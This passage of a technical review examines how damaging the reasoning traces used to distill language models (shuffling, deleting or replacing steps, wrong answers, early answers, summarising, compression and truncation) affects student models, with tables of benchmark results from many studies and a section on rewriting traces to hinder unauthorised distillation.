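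In the peer-reviewed version, Li and colleagues no longer report the collapse with random digits. They also dropped the subtitle about structure and content, limited their conclusion to fine-tuning on small datasets, and warned that it may not hold for distillation on the scale of DeepSeek's.

### Shorter traces and shorter answers

Deleting steps also shortens the training text, and the student then writes shorter answers. Its answers to AIME problems averaged about 13,100 tokens after training on intact traces, 11,900 when a third of the steps were deleted, 6,800 when two-thirds were deleted and 620 when all were deleted. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter answers could account for some of the lost accuracy.

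At full deletion, shorter output may account for most of the drop in score, since the student then writes less than it did before distillation. The student trained on NuminaMath's short solutions averaged 43.8 on the same tests, also well below the undistilled student, even though those solutions were undamaged. The full-deletion result is therefore stronger evidence that short solutions are poor training material for this student than that broken links between steps do harm.

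When 67 per cent of the steps in the training traces were replaced, the student wrote about as much on AIME (12,900 tokens) as the student trained on intact traces. Its four-test average was still 1.5 points lower than when the same share of steps was deleted, and answer length cannot explain that loss. Length could explain some of the loss when all the steps were replaced, because AIME answers then fell to 5,300 tokens.

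Shuffling keeps all the text and makes the student's answers longer, so shortness doesn't explain the loss there either. Some of the loss could come from long, circular answers that never reach a conclusion, which score zero even if their individual steps are sound.

### Counting broken references

If structure matters because later steps depend on earlier ones, the loss might simply follow the number of dependencies the damage breaks. A rough, illustrative calculation can test this on an invented trace in which each step refers to exactly one earlier step.

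Suppose an experimenter replaces a random third of the steps. A reference survives only if the step that makes it and the step it points to both remain. The probability of that is 2/3 × 2/3, or 44 per cent, so 56 per cent of references break. A full shuffle breaks a reference if it puts the earlier step after the later one, which happens half the time. Replacing a third of the steps therefore breaks slightly more references than a full shuffle, but it lowered the score by 2.6 points, compared with 10.2 for the full shuffle.

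The table shows the same calculation for the other conditions, except full deletion, which leaves no steps. For partial deletion, the calculation includes only references made by the remaining steps. The third column gives the share of adjacent pairs of steps that were also adjacent, in the same order, in the original trace.

| Damage | References broken | Original neighbours | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
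| 33% shuffled | 22–28% | 44% | 4.0 |
| 67% shuffled | 39–44% | 11% | 9.1 |
| All shuffled | 50% | almost none | 10.2 |
| 33% deleted | 33% | 67% | 4.0 |
| 67% deleted | 67% | 33% | 12.8 |
| 33% replaced | 56% | 44% | 2.6 |
| 67% replaced | 89% | 11% | 14.3 |
| All replaced | 100% | none | 21.8 |

(The ranges for partial shuffling depend on how far back the references reach.)

In seven of the eight rows, more broken references go with larger losses. The exception is replacing a third of the steps. Test noise is unlikely to explain it, because the student trained on those traces beat the fully shuffled one by 6.4 points on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench together, more than three standard errors. A count of broken references is therefore not enough to predict the loss, though that one condition is worth repeating.

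The share of original neighbours explains the losses a little better. Every condition that kept at least 44 per cent of them lost 4 points or less, while every condition that kept a third or fewer lost at least 9. Perhaps a student model can learn how reasoning moves forward as long as enough consecutive steps survive. A foreign step is also easy to recognise, whereas nothing in a shuffled trace marks which steps are out of place. But this measure does not explain why full replacement caused twice the loss of full shuffling. The gap may arise because shuffled steps still concern the right problem.

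### Wrong answers with other students

Li and colleagues trained several other students, but only on intact traces. The damage results all come from one student and one teacher, so replicating them is very important.

The finding about wrong answers has held up well. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-4B to generate 16 solutions to each of 3,000 problems. They then fine-tuned four students, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on either the 22,222 correct solutions or the 25,778 wrong ones. On five mathematics tests, with 16 answers per problem to reduce noise, the students trained on wrong solutions gained on average 94.7 per cent as much as those trained on correct ones, compared with 73 per cent in Li and colleagues' single run. Yu and colleagues' solutions were fairly short, at about 1,300 tokens. With long traces from the same teacher, a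 4-billion-parameter student's score rose from 19.1 to 46.5 when the traces were correct and to 44.4 when they were wrong.

They also tested students on the problems used in training. The 4-billion-parameter student solved 13.1 per cent of these before training, 36.4 per cent after training on correct solutions and 34.6 per cent after training on wrong ones. The student trained on wrong solutions improved despite seeing only wrong answers to these problems, so it had not simply memorised the mistakes.

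The likely reason is that a wrong answer is a mild form of damage. Yu and colleagues give an example in which the problem is a long product of fractions and nearly everything cancels. The solution uses the right method and cancels correctly, but it starts counting at 2 instead of 1, so its answer is 503/2 instead of 502. A student can still learn the whole method from it. Yu and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to small, local errors. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that two language models graded the working in 10,000 wrong-answer traces from each of the paper's datasets and judged most of it correct.

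A teacher's wrong traces tend to come from harder problems than its correct ones, and Yu and colleagues' wrong set was also 16 per cent larger than their correct set. Either difference could hide some of the harm from training on wrong traces.

*Style over Substance* (2025) likewise reports comparable results from traces that sometimes lead to wrong answers. In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025), wrong traces still helped prepare models for reinforcement learning, but traces paired with the wrong problems did not.

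Two other results suggest that distillation mainly teaches a way of working and relatively few new facts. Li and colleagues got equally good scores whether they trained all the parameters or used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, in this case fewer than 5 per cent of the total. Yu and colleagues trained two students only on problems they could already solve at least seven times out of eight, and the students improved about as much as they did when trained on a random selection. Neither experiment damaged the structure of the traces, so these results cannot show that the students learned structure.

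### Errors that do matter

Errors added deliberately to traces do more harm than errors a model makes on its own. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that student models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters improved after training on model-written traces that all ended in wrong answers, and often did better than with correct solutions written by people. But performance fell steadily as the researchers added more errors. They suggest that the wrong traces helped because they contained many sound steps and resembled the students' own writing.

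Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, give the strongest evidence against the idea that content hardly matters. They trained a 1-billion-parameter student, OLMo-2-1B, on altered solutions from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. A program changed one equation in a solution, for instance by replacing multiplication with division, and recalculated everything that followed. The layout, the number of steps and their order mostly stayed the same.

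After training on intact solutions, the student solved 43.6 per cent of the test problems, counting a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. When every training solution contained an error, the average fell to 13.8 per cent. The student had solved 22 per cent with a single attempt before any training, so the corrupted solutions made it worse.

Several differences could explain why this student was harmed so much more than Li and colleagues'. It was far smaller. The solutions were also only a few lines long, so one false equation corrupted a large part of each. Finally, the errors were consistent. A student can learn to multiply where it should divide, whereas random digits differ from trace to trace and tend to average out. This explanation fits the finding that the least harmful of the six error types was the one that put a random number into an equation.

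The final answer also affected accuracy, which fell furthest when the program attached a wrong answer to correct working and least when it attached the correct answer to wrong working. In the first case, the student learns to write an answer that does not follow from its own reasoning, which damages structure as well as content.

Misra and colleagues then trained the students further by reinforcement learning, which removed almost all of the damage and returned accuracy to about 60 per cent regardless of how corrupted the first stage had been. Students first trained on eight three-line examples with false sums reached 69.3 per cent after reinforcement learning, compared with 35 per cent for reinforcement learning alone. Errors in the distillation data may therefore do little harm if developers plan such a second stage, but consistent errors can greatly reduce the accuracy of a student that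 receives only distillation.

### Structural damage with other students

Researchers have done less to replicate the structural half of the claim. The closest attempt is by a different team, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*. They collected correct traces for about 500,000 mathematics problems from two teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. They then deleted a random 10 per cent of the steps from every trace and retrained two students, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B.

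The effect depended on the teacher. Both students clearly got worse with traces from gpt-oss-120b, but they lost very little with traces from DeepSeek-R1, and their scores even rose on a few tests.

Li, Xi and colleagues attribute this to how the two teachers reason. In the gpt-oss-120b traces, 74.6 per cent of the steps continue the current argument and 22.5 per cent propose a different approach, compared with 62.0 and 33.3 per cent in the DeepSeek-R1 traces. Deleting a step from a continuous argument removes something that later steps need, while deleting an idea that the teacher soon abandoned may remove nothing of value.

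This result extends the finding about deletion to much larger training sets, addressing one of the limits that Li and colleagues set on their conclusion. It also means that no single figure can describe how much deleting steps harms the student. The traces in the Berkeley experiment all came from QwQ-32B-Preview, and the same damage to another teacher's traces might have harmed the student considerably more or less.

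The evidence on shuffling and replacement still comes mainly from that one experiment. Ding and colleagues built on it to design a reordering that people can still read, which puts each conclusion before its reasoning, but they combined this with other changes. Order may also matter less to a model that only has to read a trace. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) found that rearranging the lines of a finished trace hardly affected a model's ability to extract the answer.

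## Why step order matters more for writing a trace than for reading one

Shuffling every step of the training traces cost Li and colleagues' student most of its gain from distillation. Yet a model that only has to read a shuffled trace can usually still find the answer in it. The usual explanation concerns the way a student writes:

- It writes from left to right, so each token can depend only on the question and the text before it.
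- It can do only a limited amount of computation before it commits to each token.
- When a conclusion comes before its derivation, and reaching it takes more computation than that, the student has to guess.
- Training on many such conclusions therefore teaches the student to guess.

By design, these models write from left to right and pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, which limits the computation behind that token. Experiments are needed to find out how much a model can work out within that limit. A student might reach many conclusions without writing out the steps, or learn the method from a derivation even when it comes after the conclusion.

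Suppose a trace opens with its answer, and the student can only narrow that answer down to three equally likely options. The student minimises its loss by giving each a probability of one third, which gives a loss of about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3). More examples of the same kind will not lower that loss. On a new problem, the student will guess one of the three and be wrong two times in three. The rest of the trace may make things worse, because the derivation in the training data always agrees with the answer above it, so the student also learns to write derivations that support whatever answer it has already given.

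### Short rationales before and after the answer

Some early evidence on order came from much shorter texts. In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) had a teacher model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, write brief explanations, called rationales, for three sets of multiple-choice questions that test common sense. The rationales averaged 36 tokens, compared with about 6,100 for DeepSeek's mathematics traces. The students were three small models, GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B. Some learned to write the rationale before the answer and others after it, and in some runs the researchers shuffled the words of the rationale. A student that learned to answer first can stop after the answer when tested, so it never has to write the rationale.

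The last column of the table averages the three students over the three question sets.

| Training text | GPT-2 on CommonsenseQA | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.1 | 64.9 |
| Rationale, then answer | 67.2 | 69.9 |
| Shuffled rationale, then answer | 34.6 | 32.7 |
| Answer, then rationale | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| Answer, then shuffled rationale | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Answer, then 15 key tokens | 71.3 | 74.2 |
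| Answer, then 15 key tokens, shuffled | 71.2 | 73.8 |

Students trained on shuffled rationales that came before the answer did far worse than students trained without rationales, while shuffling rationales that came after the answer had almost no effect. The first group probably did so badly partly because they sometimes failed to give any answer. QuaRel, one of the three datasets, offers two options per question, so guessing should score about 50 per cent, but this group scored between 21 and 45.

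Wadhwa and colleagues saw such failures when they replaced some of the rationale's tokens with a placeholder. Students trained to write a heavily masked rationale before the answer often produced placeholders until they hit the length limit. Masking up to about 20 per cent of the tokens made little difference, whether the rationale came before or after the answer. With 60 per cent masked, students that wrote the rationale first did worse than students with no rationale, while those that answered first still benefited somewhat. With more than that masked, the students that answered first matched those with no rationale.

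The 15 key tokens in the table are those with the most influence on the answer, according to a method called integrated gradients. They worked as well as the full rationale, regardless of their order. Fifteen words that were only similar in meaning to the answer did not help, so the useful tokens seem to be those that connect the question to the answer. A student can learn that connection from jumbled words, provided it does not have to write them before answering.

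For every student on every question set, the intact rationale helped more when it came after the answer than before it. This counts against the argument about guessing, because if the benefit came from working before answering, the students that answered immediately should have done worse.

There are two likely reasons, and neither applies to long mathematical traces. First, these questions mostly require a fact or an association, so there is little to calculate before answering. Second, the teacher was given the correct answer before it wrote the rationales, and the printed example begins "The answer is B because". A student trained on such rationales gives its answer in the first few words of the rationale, whether the rationale comes before or after the final answer. Placing the rationale first then only adds a chance of error before the final answer.

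### Reading a finished trace

A model can read a shuffled trace without having to write one. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* tested how three large models, OLMo-3.1-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1-671B, read altered traces. Each model first wrote traces for problems from AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and CodeElo, a set of competitive programming problems. The researchers then altered the traces and returned each one to the model that had written it. They added the words "Thus, the answer is" or, for programming, the start of a block of code, so that the model had to answer at once.

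That forced opening matters because a model that can keep writing may solve the problem from scratch. With no trace, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 46 per cent of the AIME problems when it could write freely and none when it had to answer immediately.

This table averages the scores of the three models when they had to answer immediately.

| Trace supplied | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | CodeElo |
|---|---|---|---|
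| Intact | 86.0 | 69.4 | 56.5 |
| Lines shuffled | 86.2 | 68.5 | 50.2 |
| All words shuffled | 76.5 | 57.7 | 19.5 |
| All tokens shuffled | 7.0 | 42.4 | 20.4 |
| No trace | 1.3 | 42.4 | 9.8 |

The paper's abstract says that shuffling lines lowers scores by less than 0.5 points, which is true for AIME but not for CodeElo, where the three models lost between 2.5 and 9.6 points, or for GPQA-Diamond, where OLMo lost 2.5. Scores may fall more on CodeElo because the model still has to write a whole program, whereas an AIME answer is a single number that it can copy. Shuffling tokens ruined AIME scores because it breaks up words and numbers, so a number such as 196 may no longer appear in the trace.

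Copying explains only part of the tolerance. When the researchers masked every occurrence of the correct answer in the AIME traces, GPT-OSS's score fell from 91.3 to 73.3. Shuffling the lines as well lowered it only to 71.3. Even then, the model had very little left to work out. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to add up all the number bases that meet a certain condition, and the trace finds the bases 21 and 49 and adds them to get 70. With every "70" masked, the trace still contains 21 + 49, which a large model can add in one step.

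This is consistent with the harm that shuffled traces do in training. Suppose the line "21 + 49 = 70" moves to the top of the trace. A reader can find it there as easily as at the bottom, because it sees the whole trace before writing anything. But a student in training has to predict that line from the question alone, before seeing the steps that show the bases are 21 and 49.

Disorder seems to do more harm when a model still has reasoning to do than when the reasoning is already finished. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) cites an experiment in which performance fell by over 30 per cent when a problem's premises were not given in the order the reasoning uses them. The models in that experiment had to write the derivation themselves.

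### Answers too hard to work out silently

The reading experiment also roughly shows how much a model can compute before it answers. When three large models had to answer immediately, without a trace, they got almost no AIME problems right but averaged 42 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing gives 25 per cent. Multiple-choice questions are therefore a weak test of whether order matters.

Multiplication is a much stronger example. In *Next-Token Prediction Task Assumes Optimal Data Ordering for LLM Training*, An, Imani and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B to multiply four-digit numbers, using a million problems with written working. They arranged the same steps in three ways: the working in its natural order and then the answer, the reversed working and then the answer, or the answer and then the reversed working.

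The students trained to give the answer first got no products right on 1,000 test problems at any stage of training. Students trained on reversed working with the answer last got a few complete solutions right late in training, and those trained on the natural order learned much faster.

The middle digits of 2,345 × 6,789 = 15,920,205 depend on carries from many partial products. A student that answers first has to write those digits before it has written any of the partial products. The training text contained all the partial products, but placed them after the answer. Seeing them in that position throughout training did not teach the students to do the calculation without writing out the steps first.

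A Gemma-2B that started from random parameters also scored zero, so habits from earlier training are not the cause. An and colleagues found a second harm, slower learning. The first step of the working splits a number into thousands, hundreds, tens and units, which requires only the question. Students trained on the natural order learned this step almost perfectly within 2,500 training steps. Students that saw the answer first took much longer, apparently because they were learning to relate this step to the text before it. After 50,000 training steps on reversed working, a student also learned the natural order more slowly than one that had never seen the reversed version.

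Order can matter for reading too, at least while a small model is still learning how to use what it reads. In one of their experiments, they trained Gemma-2B with a loss that covered only the final answer, so the student read the working but never had to produce it. It still learned better from the natural order, perhaps because reversing the working puts the last sum, which gives the answer directly, furthest from the answer.

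Sato, Kawamoto and Kera (2025), in *Discovering Learning-Friendly Generation Orders for Sequential Computation*, isolated the effect of order with even simpler material. In one of their tasks, the model receives a list of numbers x₁, x₂, … and has to write a second list:

y₁ = x₁, and then yᵢ = max(xᵢ + yᵢ₋₁, 0).

Suppose each output number is the previous output plus the next input, or 0 if that sum is negative, so the input 3, −5, 4, 2 gives 3, 0, 4, 6. A model writing the output forwards needs only one addition and one check for each number, while a model writing it backwards has to start with the 6, which means working through the entire chain before writing anything. With lists of 20 numbers, small models trained on the forward order got 99.6 per cent of the lists completely right, and those trained on the reverse order got 5.6 per cent. In five other tasks of the same kind, the forward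 order gave 100 per cent and the reverse order gave between 0.1 and 9.4 per cent.

Reasoning traces tolerate poor ordering better than this. Sato and colleagues point out that ordinary language has many predictable word pairs and other hints, so models keep moderate accuracy even when the order is poor. That fits the results for long traces, where full shuffling lowered the score of Li and colleagues' student to 56.1 rather than zero.

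A trace can also be hard to learn even when every premise comes before the step that uses it. In simulations of systems with several interacting variables, Sato and colleagues compared orders that all met this condition and found some far easier to learn than others. This may help explain why the count of broken references in the previous section only imperfectly predicted how much harm the damage did.

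Some statements that look like conclusions should come earlier. An and colleagues use the example of proving that x² + 4x + 5 is always positive. A textbook might first rewrite the expression as x² + 4x + 4 + 1, then as (x + 2)² + 1, and only then mention that a square is never negative. The first rewriting is hard to predict without knowing its purpose. An and colleagues suggest stating the fact about squares first to make the rewriting easier to predict, though they did not train a student on proofs rearranged this way. The student can recall that fact because it is general knowledge, but has to work out a result specific to the problem, such as a product or a number of cases.

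### Early answers in long traces

None of these experiments on writing order used the long traces that reasoning models produce. The best evidence on long traces comes from Lee and colleagues, whose model lost about 16 points on MATH-500 after training on traces it had written after being shown the correct answer. The answer appeared within the first fifth of the text in 47 per cent of those traces, compared with 27 per cent of traces written from the question alone.

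To test whether the early answers were responsible, they split the 935 traces written with the answer in view into 438 where the answer appeared early and 497 where it did not, and trained a separate model on each group. The model trained on the early-answer traces scored 64.2 on MATH-500, and the other scored 86.2. Two repeats with different random seeds also gave large gaps. One group's problems might have been worse training material, so they also trained a model on the ordinary traces for each group's problems. Those models scored 94.0 and 94.8, which rules that explanation out.

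They then deleted the line in each of the 438 traces where the answer first appeared. This removed only about 1.4 per cent of a typical trace, but the retrained model scored 88.8 instead of 64.2. A single unsupported answer near the start seems to cause most of the damage.

An early answer in a trace does not by itself harm the model trained on it. Almost half of the ordinary traces for those 438 problems also contained the answer in the first fifth, presumably because many of the problems were easy. The model trained on ordinary traces still did well. The difference is probably that the model writing an ordinary trace had already worked out the answer by then, or had come across the number by chance.

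The harm also grew with difficulty, as expected if the model can work out easy answers without writing out the steps. On MATH-500, the model lost nothing on the easiest level, 14 to 15 points on the next two levels, and 19 to 21 points on the hardest two. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the score fell from 71.7 to 44.4. Lee and colleagues found no reliable loss on multiple-choice questions from GPQA-Diamond and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This supports the suspicion that multiple-choice results such as those of Wadhwa and colleagues do not hold for long derivations.

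The harmed model seems to have become worse at searching for an answer as well as quicker to name one, so the claim that such training teaches guessing is only partly right. It gave its answer early 49 per cent of the time, against 37 per cent for the model trained on ordinary traces, even though it was no longer being shown an answer. In one run, 74 per cent of its wrong responses contained the final answer early, compared with 45 per cent of its correct ones, which looks like guessing followed by justification. But it also failed to reach any answer on 7.4 per cent of problems, against 0.4 per cent for the other model, and it wrote at greater length even though its training traces had been shorter.

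Changing the instructions can be enough to fix this. When the model was still given the answer but told to derive it from scratch and reveal it only at the end, training on the resulting traces gave a score of 90.7 instead of 78.9.

### Rewriting traces to hinder distillation

If conclusions that come too early make traces hard to learn from, a company could deliberately move conclusions earlier to make its traces poor training material. Ding and colleagues built a rewriting method called PART on this idea. The rearranged traces should still be useful to customers, because people are used to reading a conclusion before its support, as with a lemma and its proof.

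PART makes two changes to each segment of a trace. It first turns self-talk such as "Hmm" and "let's see" into plain statements, because Ding and colleagues think these words have an outsized influence on training. It then moves the sentences that contain a few important sub-conclusions in front of the reasoning that leads to them. GPT-4o did the rewriting at first, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model then learned to do it with about 4 per cent extra computation.

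The rewritten traces stay close to the originals. In a fuzzy text-matching test, 91 per cent of the original segments had a recognisable counterpart in the rewritten traces, compared with 18 per cent in summaries. In a survey of 31 respondents, most judged the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals.

Ding and colleagues then trained students on original and rewritten traces from two public collections, Bespoke-Stratos-17k and OpenThoughts-114k. The scores are averages over MATH-500, AIME 2024, LiveCodeBench and GPQA-Diamond.

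| Student | Training set | Original traces | Rewritten traces | Loss in points | Loss in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Bespoke-Stratos | 32.4 | 25.9 | 6.5 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Bespoke-Stratos | 49.9 | 42.3 | 7.7 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Bespoke-Stratos | 46.0 | 35.8 | 10.2 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Bespoke-Stratos | 60.8 | 49.8 | 11.1 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bespoke-Stratos | 69.8 | 63.7 | 6.1 | 9 |
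| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | OpenThoughts | 56.1 | 43.6 | 12.5 | 22 |

Every student trained on rewritten traces did worse on every test. With OpenThoughts, even students trained on many rewritten traces scored below those trained on far fewer originals.

On AIME 2024, the 14-billion-parameter student fell from 43.75 to 25.83, a much larger drop than the 32-billion-parameter student's 7.3 points. All the students lost a larger share of their score on AIME than on the easier MATH-500. We would expect this from the argument about guessing, but we would also expect it from almost any other kind of damage, because a long solution offers more chances to go wrong.

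It is unknown how much of the loss comes from reordering, because the scores are only for reordering and removing self-talk together. Removing self-talk could account for some of it. When Li and colleagues removed all the keywords from their traces, their student lost 3.3 points, although on a different set of tests. The reordering may also be milder than it sounds. In Ding and colleagues' rewritten example, the sentence that moves to the front describes the goal of the problem, which a student could take straight from the question without guessing.

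Without scores for the undistilled students, a company that wants to stop competitors from copying its model can't tell how much of the gain from distillation remains after it rewrites its traces. It needs to know this because competitors still have a reason to collect rewritten traces if they improve a student.

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, say that PART preserves meaning well but has "limited anti-distillation effects". They do not test it against their own method, in which a language model repeatedly revises the rewriting instructions to harm trial students as much as possible. Students with 1 to 3 billion parameters, trained on traces rewritten with those instructions, scored below 20 per cent on both school word problems and MATH. Rewriting can therefore do a lot of damage while keeping the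 answers in the traces correct. But the instructions were selected for the harm they caused, not for changing the order of steps, so the result adds little evidence that order matters.

Separating the effects of PART's two changes would require training four students of each size: one on the original traces, one on traces without self-talk, one on reordered traces, and one on traces with both changes. It would also require a score for each model before distillation.

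## What summaries, compression and truncation take away

Some providers summarise their traces to hinder distillation, while other developers shorten traces because long ones take more compute to train on and lead to long answers. The harm to the student depends on which parts of the trace are removed.

In the earlier trace, the model finds n = 9, the smallest multiple of 3 that is one less than a multiple of 5. If the model had checked this answer twice, deleting the second check would remove nothing that another step needs. Deleting the guess of 4 and its rejection also leaves a coherent argument, but the student no longer sees a failed attempt lead to a new method. Cutting off the reasoning after the rejection but keeping the final answer puts "Wait, 4 is not a multiple of 3" directly before 9, and nothing in the remaining text supports that answer.

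Cutting a trace off midway clearly corrupts its structure, because it removes steps the answer depends on. Deleting failed attempts is a milder case, and deleting repetition hardly counts as corruption. A summary usually drops both repetition and failed attempts.

### Removing repeated and failed attempts

Luo, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought*, tested the removal of repetition separately from the removal of errors. Their method, DLCoT, has five stages:

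1. A language model divides the trace into a restatement of the problem, the exploration of approaches, the verification and the conclusion.
2. It divides the exploration and verification into individual approaches and checks.
3. Similar approaches go into one group. The model labels each approach as correct, incorrect or incomplete, and quotes any errors in its calculations.
4. The researchers delete the approaches they have chosen to remove.
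5. Small edits make the remaining text read coherently.

The traces came from QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, and all of them ended in correct answers. The researchers removed one, two or all of the repeated approaches, starting from the end of the trace and keeping at least one from each group. They then took the traces with no repeats and deleted the approaches and steps marked as wrong, keeping the path to the correct answer.

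| Student | Teacher | Test | Full traces | No repeats | No repeats or errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | QwQ | MATH-500 | 85.3 | 87.7 | 84.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | QwQ | AIME 2024 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 33.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | QwQ | MATH-500 | 65.3 | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | QwQ | AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 23.3 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | MATH-500 | 91.7 | 91.4 | 88.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2024 | 46.7 | 53.3 | 40.0 |
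| Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1 | MATH-500 | 61.7 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 8.3 | 6.7 |

Across GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME, removing all the repeats raised the score in 10 of 12 comparisons, and then removing the errors lowered it in 10 of 12. The AIME differences amount to four problems at most, so MATH-500 is the better guide. On MATH-500, removing the repeats changed scores by −0.3 to +4.4 points, which is small enough that some of it could be chance. Then removing the errors lowered the scores of three of the four students by 3.2 to 6.9 points, while Llama-3.1-8B gained 2.7.

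It is therefore safer to conclude that repetition can be removed without harm than that removing it makes students more accurate. Removing only some of it gave erratic results. With DeepSeek-R1's traces, the 14-billion-parameter student's AIME score fell from 46.7 to 38.3 when one or two repeats were removed, but rose to 53.3 when all of them were removed.

Removing repeats from the training traces sometimes made a distilled model's outputs much shorter. Llama-3.1-70B averaged 12,700 tokens per MATH-500 problem after training on full traces and 2,900 after training on traces without repeats. Its score before distillation was 68.0, slightly higher than after training on full traces and slightly lower than after training on traces without repeats.

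Luo, Song and colleagues suggest two reasons why deleting errors did harm. Many of the deleted mistakes were ones the trace later corrected, so the deletion damaged examples of self-correction. Students trained on the edited traces also tried fewer distinct approaches. Deleting each mistake together with its correction would help separate these explanations, because no correction would be left without its mistake.

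This result seems to conflict with *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, which found that cutting failed branches helped. But the model in that study only had to continue a partly written trace, and a failed branch could mislead it. A student in training can learn from the same branch to recognise and abandon a failed approach.

### Compressing the whole trace

DLCoT keeps most of the teacher's wording, but in *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham had other models rewrite each entire trace. Their two teachers, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and gpt-oss-120B, each produced about 283,000 traces with correct answers. Llama-3.3-70B and the smaller Ministral-3-14B then wrote shorter versions under instructions to keep the essential logical steps, the key insights and the answer. These versions were 8.6 to 21.0 per cent as long as the originals, measured in characters.

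The researchers trained four students in 48 main runs, some by full fine-tuning and others with LoRA. The table covers full fine-tuning on the Qwen teacher's traces. Output is the average number of tokens the student wrote per question, with a limit of 8,192.

| Student | Traces | Training tokens (millions) | Output | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Full | 635 | 2,813 | 53.2 |
| | Llama-compressed | 102 | 2,097 | 48.1 |
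| | Ministral-compressed | 74 | 179 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full | 589 | 2,622 | 71.5 |
| | Llama-compressed | 97 | 232 | 66.5 |
| | Ministral-compressed | 71 | 166 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Full | 635 | 1,814 | 86.6 |
| | Llama-compressed | 102 | 223 | 83.4 |
| | Ministral-compressed | 74 | 232 | 81.7 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Full | 600 | 2,261 | 81.5 |
| | Llama-compressed | 113 | 323 | 76.9 |
| | Ministral-compressed | 87 | 468 | 75.4 |

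(The smallest student's output of 2,097 tokens is misleading. Its typical answer was short, but on 23 per cent of questions it failed to stop and ran into the limit.)

Full traces gave the highest accuracy in all 14 combinations of teacher, student and training method. Compressed traces made training 2.0 to 7.6 times faster but lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points for a 9-billion-parameter student. A developer who has to serve many users cheaply might accept that loss.

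The smallest student lost only 2 to 3 points when it trained with LoRA on the Qwen teacher's compressed traces, but it lost about 6 points with gpt-oss-120B as the teacher, more than the 9-billion-parameter student did. The small loss with Qwen is therefore weak evidence that small students have little use for the full text.

These losses can't be compared with the gain from distillation, because the study gives no scores for the undistilled students. Some of the loss may come from shorter answers at test time. The 9-billion-parameter student wrote about eight times as much after training on full traces, and writing out more steps can help a model even if it learned nothing more from the traces.

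The results also depend on the questions. About 63 per cent of the Qwen teacher's traces were for medical questions and another 31 per cent were for multiple-choice algebra problems, so few of them needed a long search. Among the three larger students, full traces had the biggest advantage in medicine, at 4.7 to 8.5 points. The researchers think that medical traces are full of facts, such as drug names and doses, so a compressor can remove little without losing something useful.

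Compression raised the mathematics scores of one student, Llama-3.1-8B. With full fine-tuning, it scored 67.1 after training on the Qwen teacher's full traces and 70.2 after training on Llama's compressed ones. With LoRA, compression raised the score from 45.8 to 58.1. This student often hit the output limit after training on full traces, and an unfinished answer scores zero. When the teacher was gpt-oss-120B, whose traces are about half as long, the student hit the limit less often and did better with full traces than with compressed ones.

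A compressor could also have introduced errors. To check for this, the researchers had gpt-oss-120B compare the Qwen teacher's traces with their compressed versions, and it rated 98 per cent of the versions faithful. This is good evidence that compressors rarely invented claims. But the researchers told gpt-oss-120B that omitting false starts was acceptable, so a version with every failed attempt removed could still pass, and the check doesn't show whether compressors preserved the search.

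### Cutting a trace off

The same researchers also tested whether compressed traces worked only because they were short. They cut each of the Qwen teacher's traces down to its opening, matching the number of tokens in Ministral's version, and left the final answer in place. On average, Ministral's versions had less than a tenth of the original characters. Seven more training runs used these truncated traces.

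By overall accuracy, truncation looks almost harmless for the larger students. The 9-billion-parameter student scored 83.0 after full fine-tuning on truncated traces, slightly above its 81.7 with Ministral's. Mathematics gives a very different picture:

| Student | Full | Llama-compressed | Ministral-compressed | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 64.1 | 49.9 | 52.6 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.1 | 70.2 | 68.1 | 37.7 |
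| Qwen3.5-9B | 95.4 | 92.1 | 89.5 | 61.5 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 94.6 | 88.6 | 87.8 | 45.3 |

This is hard to see in the overall figure because mathematics made up less than 15 per cent of the test questions, and most of the others were multiple-choice questions that a capable student can often answer without much working. In mathematics, the 9-billion-parameter student scored 28 points lower when trained on truncated traces than when trained on rewritten traces of the same length, so shortness can't be the reason for the lower score.

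The student's training loss did not indicate a problem. It was lower for truncated traces than for Ministral's in every run, probably because the opening of a trace largely restates the question and is easy to predict.

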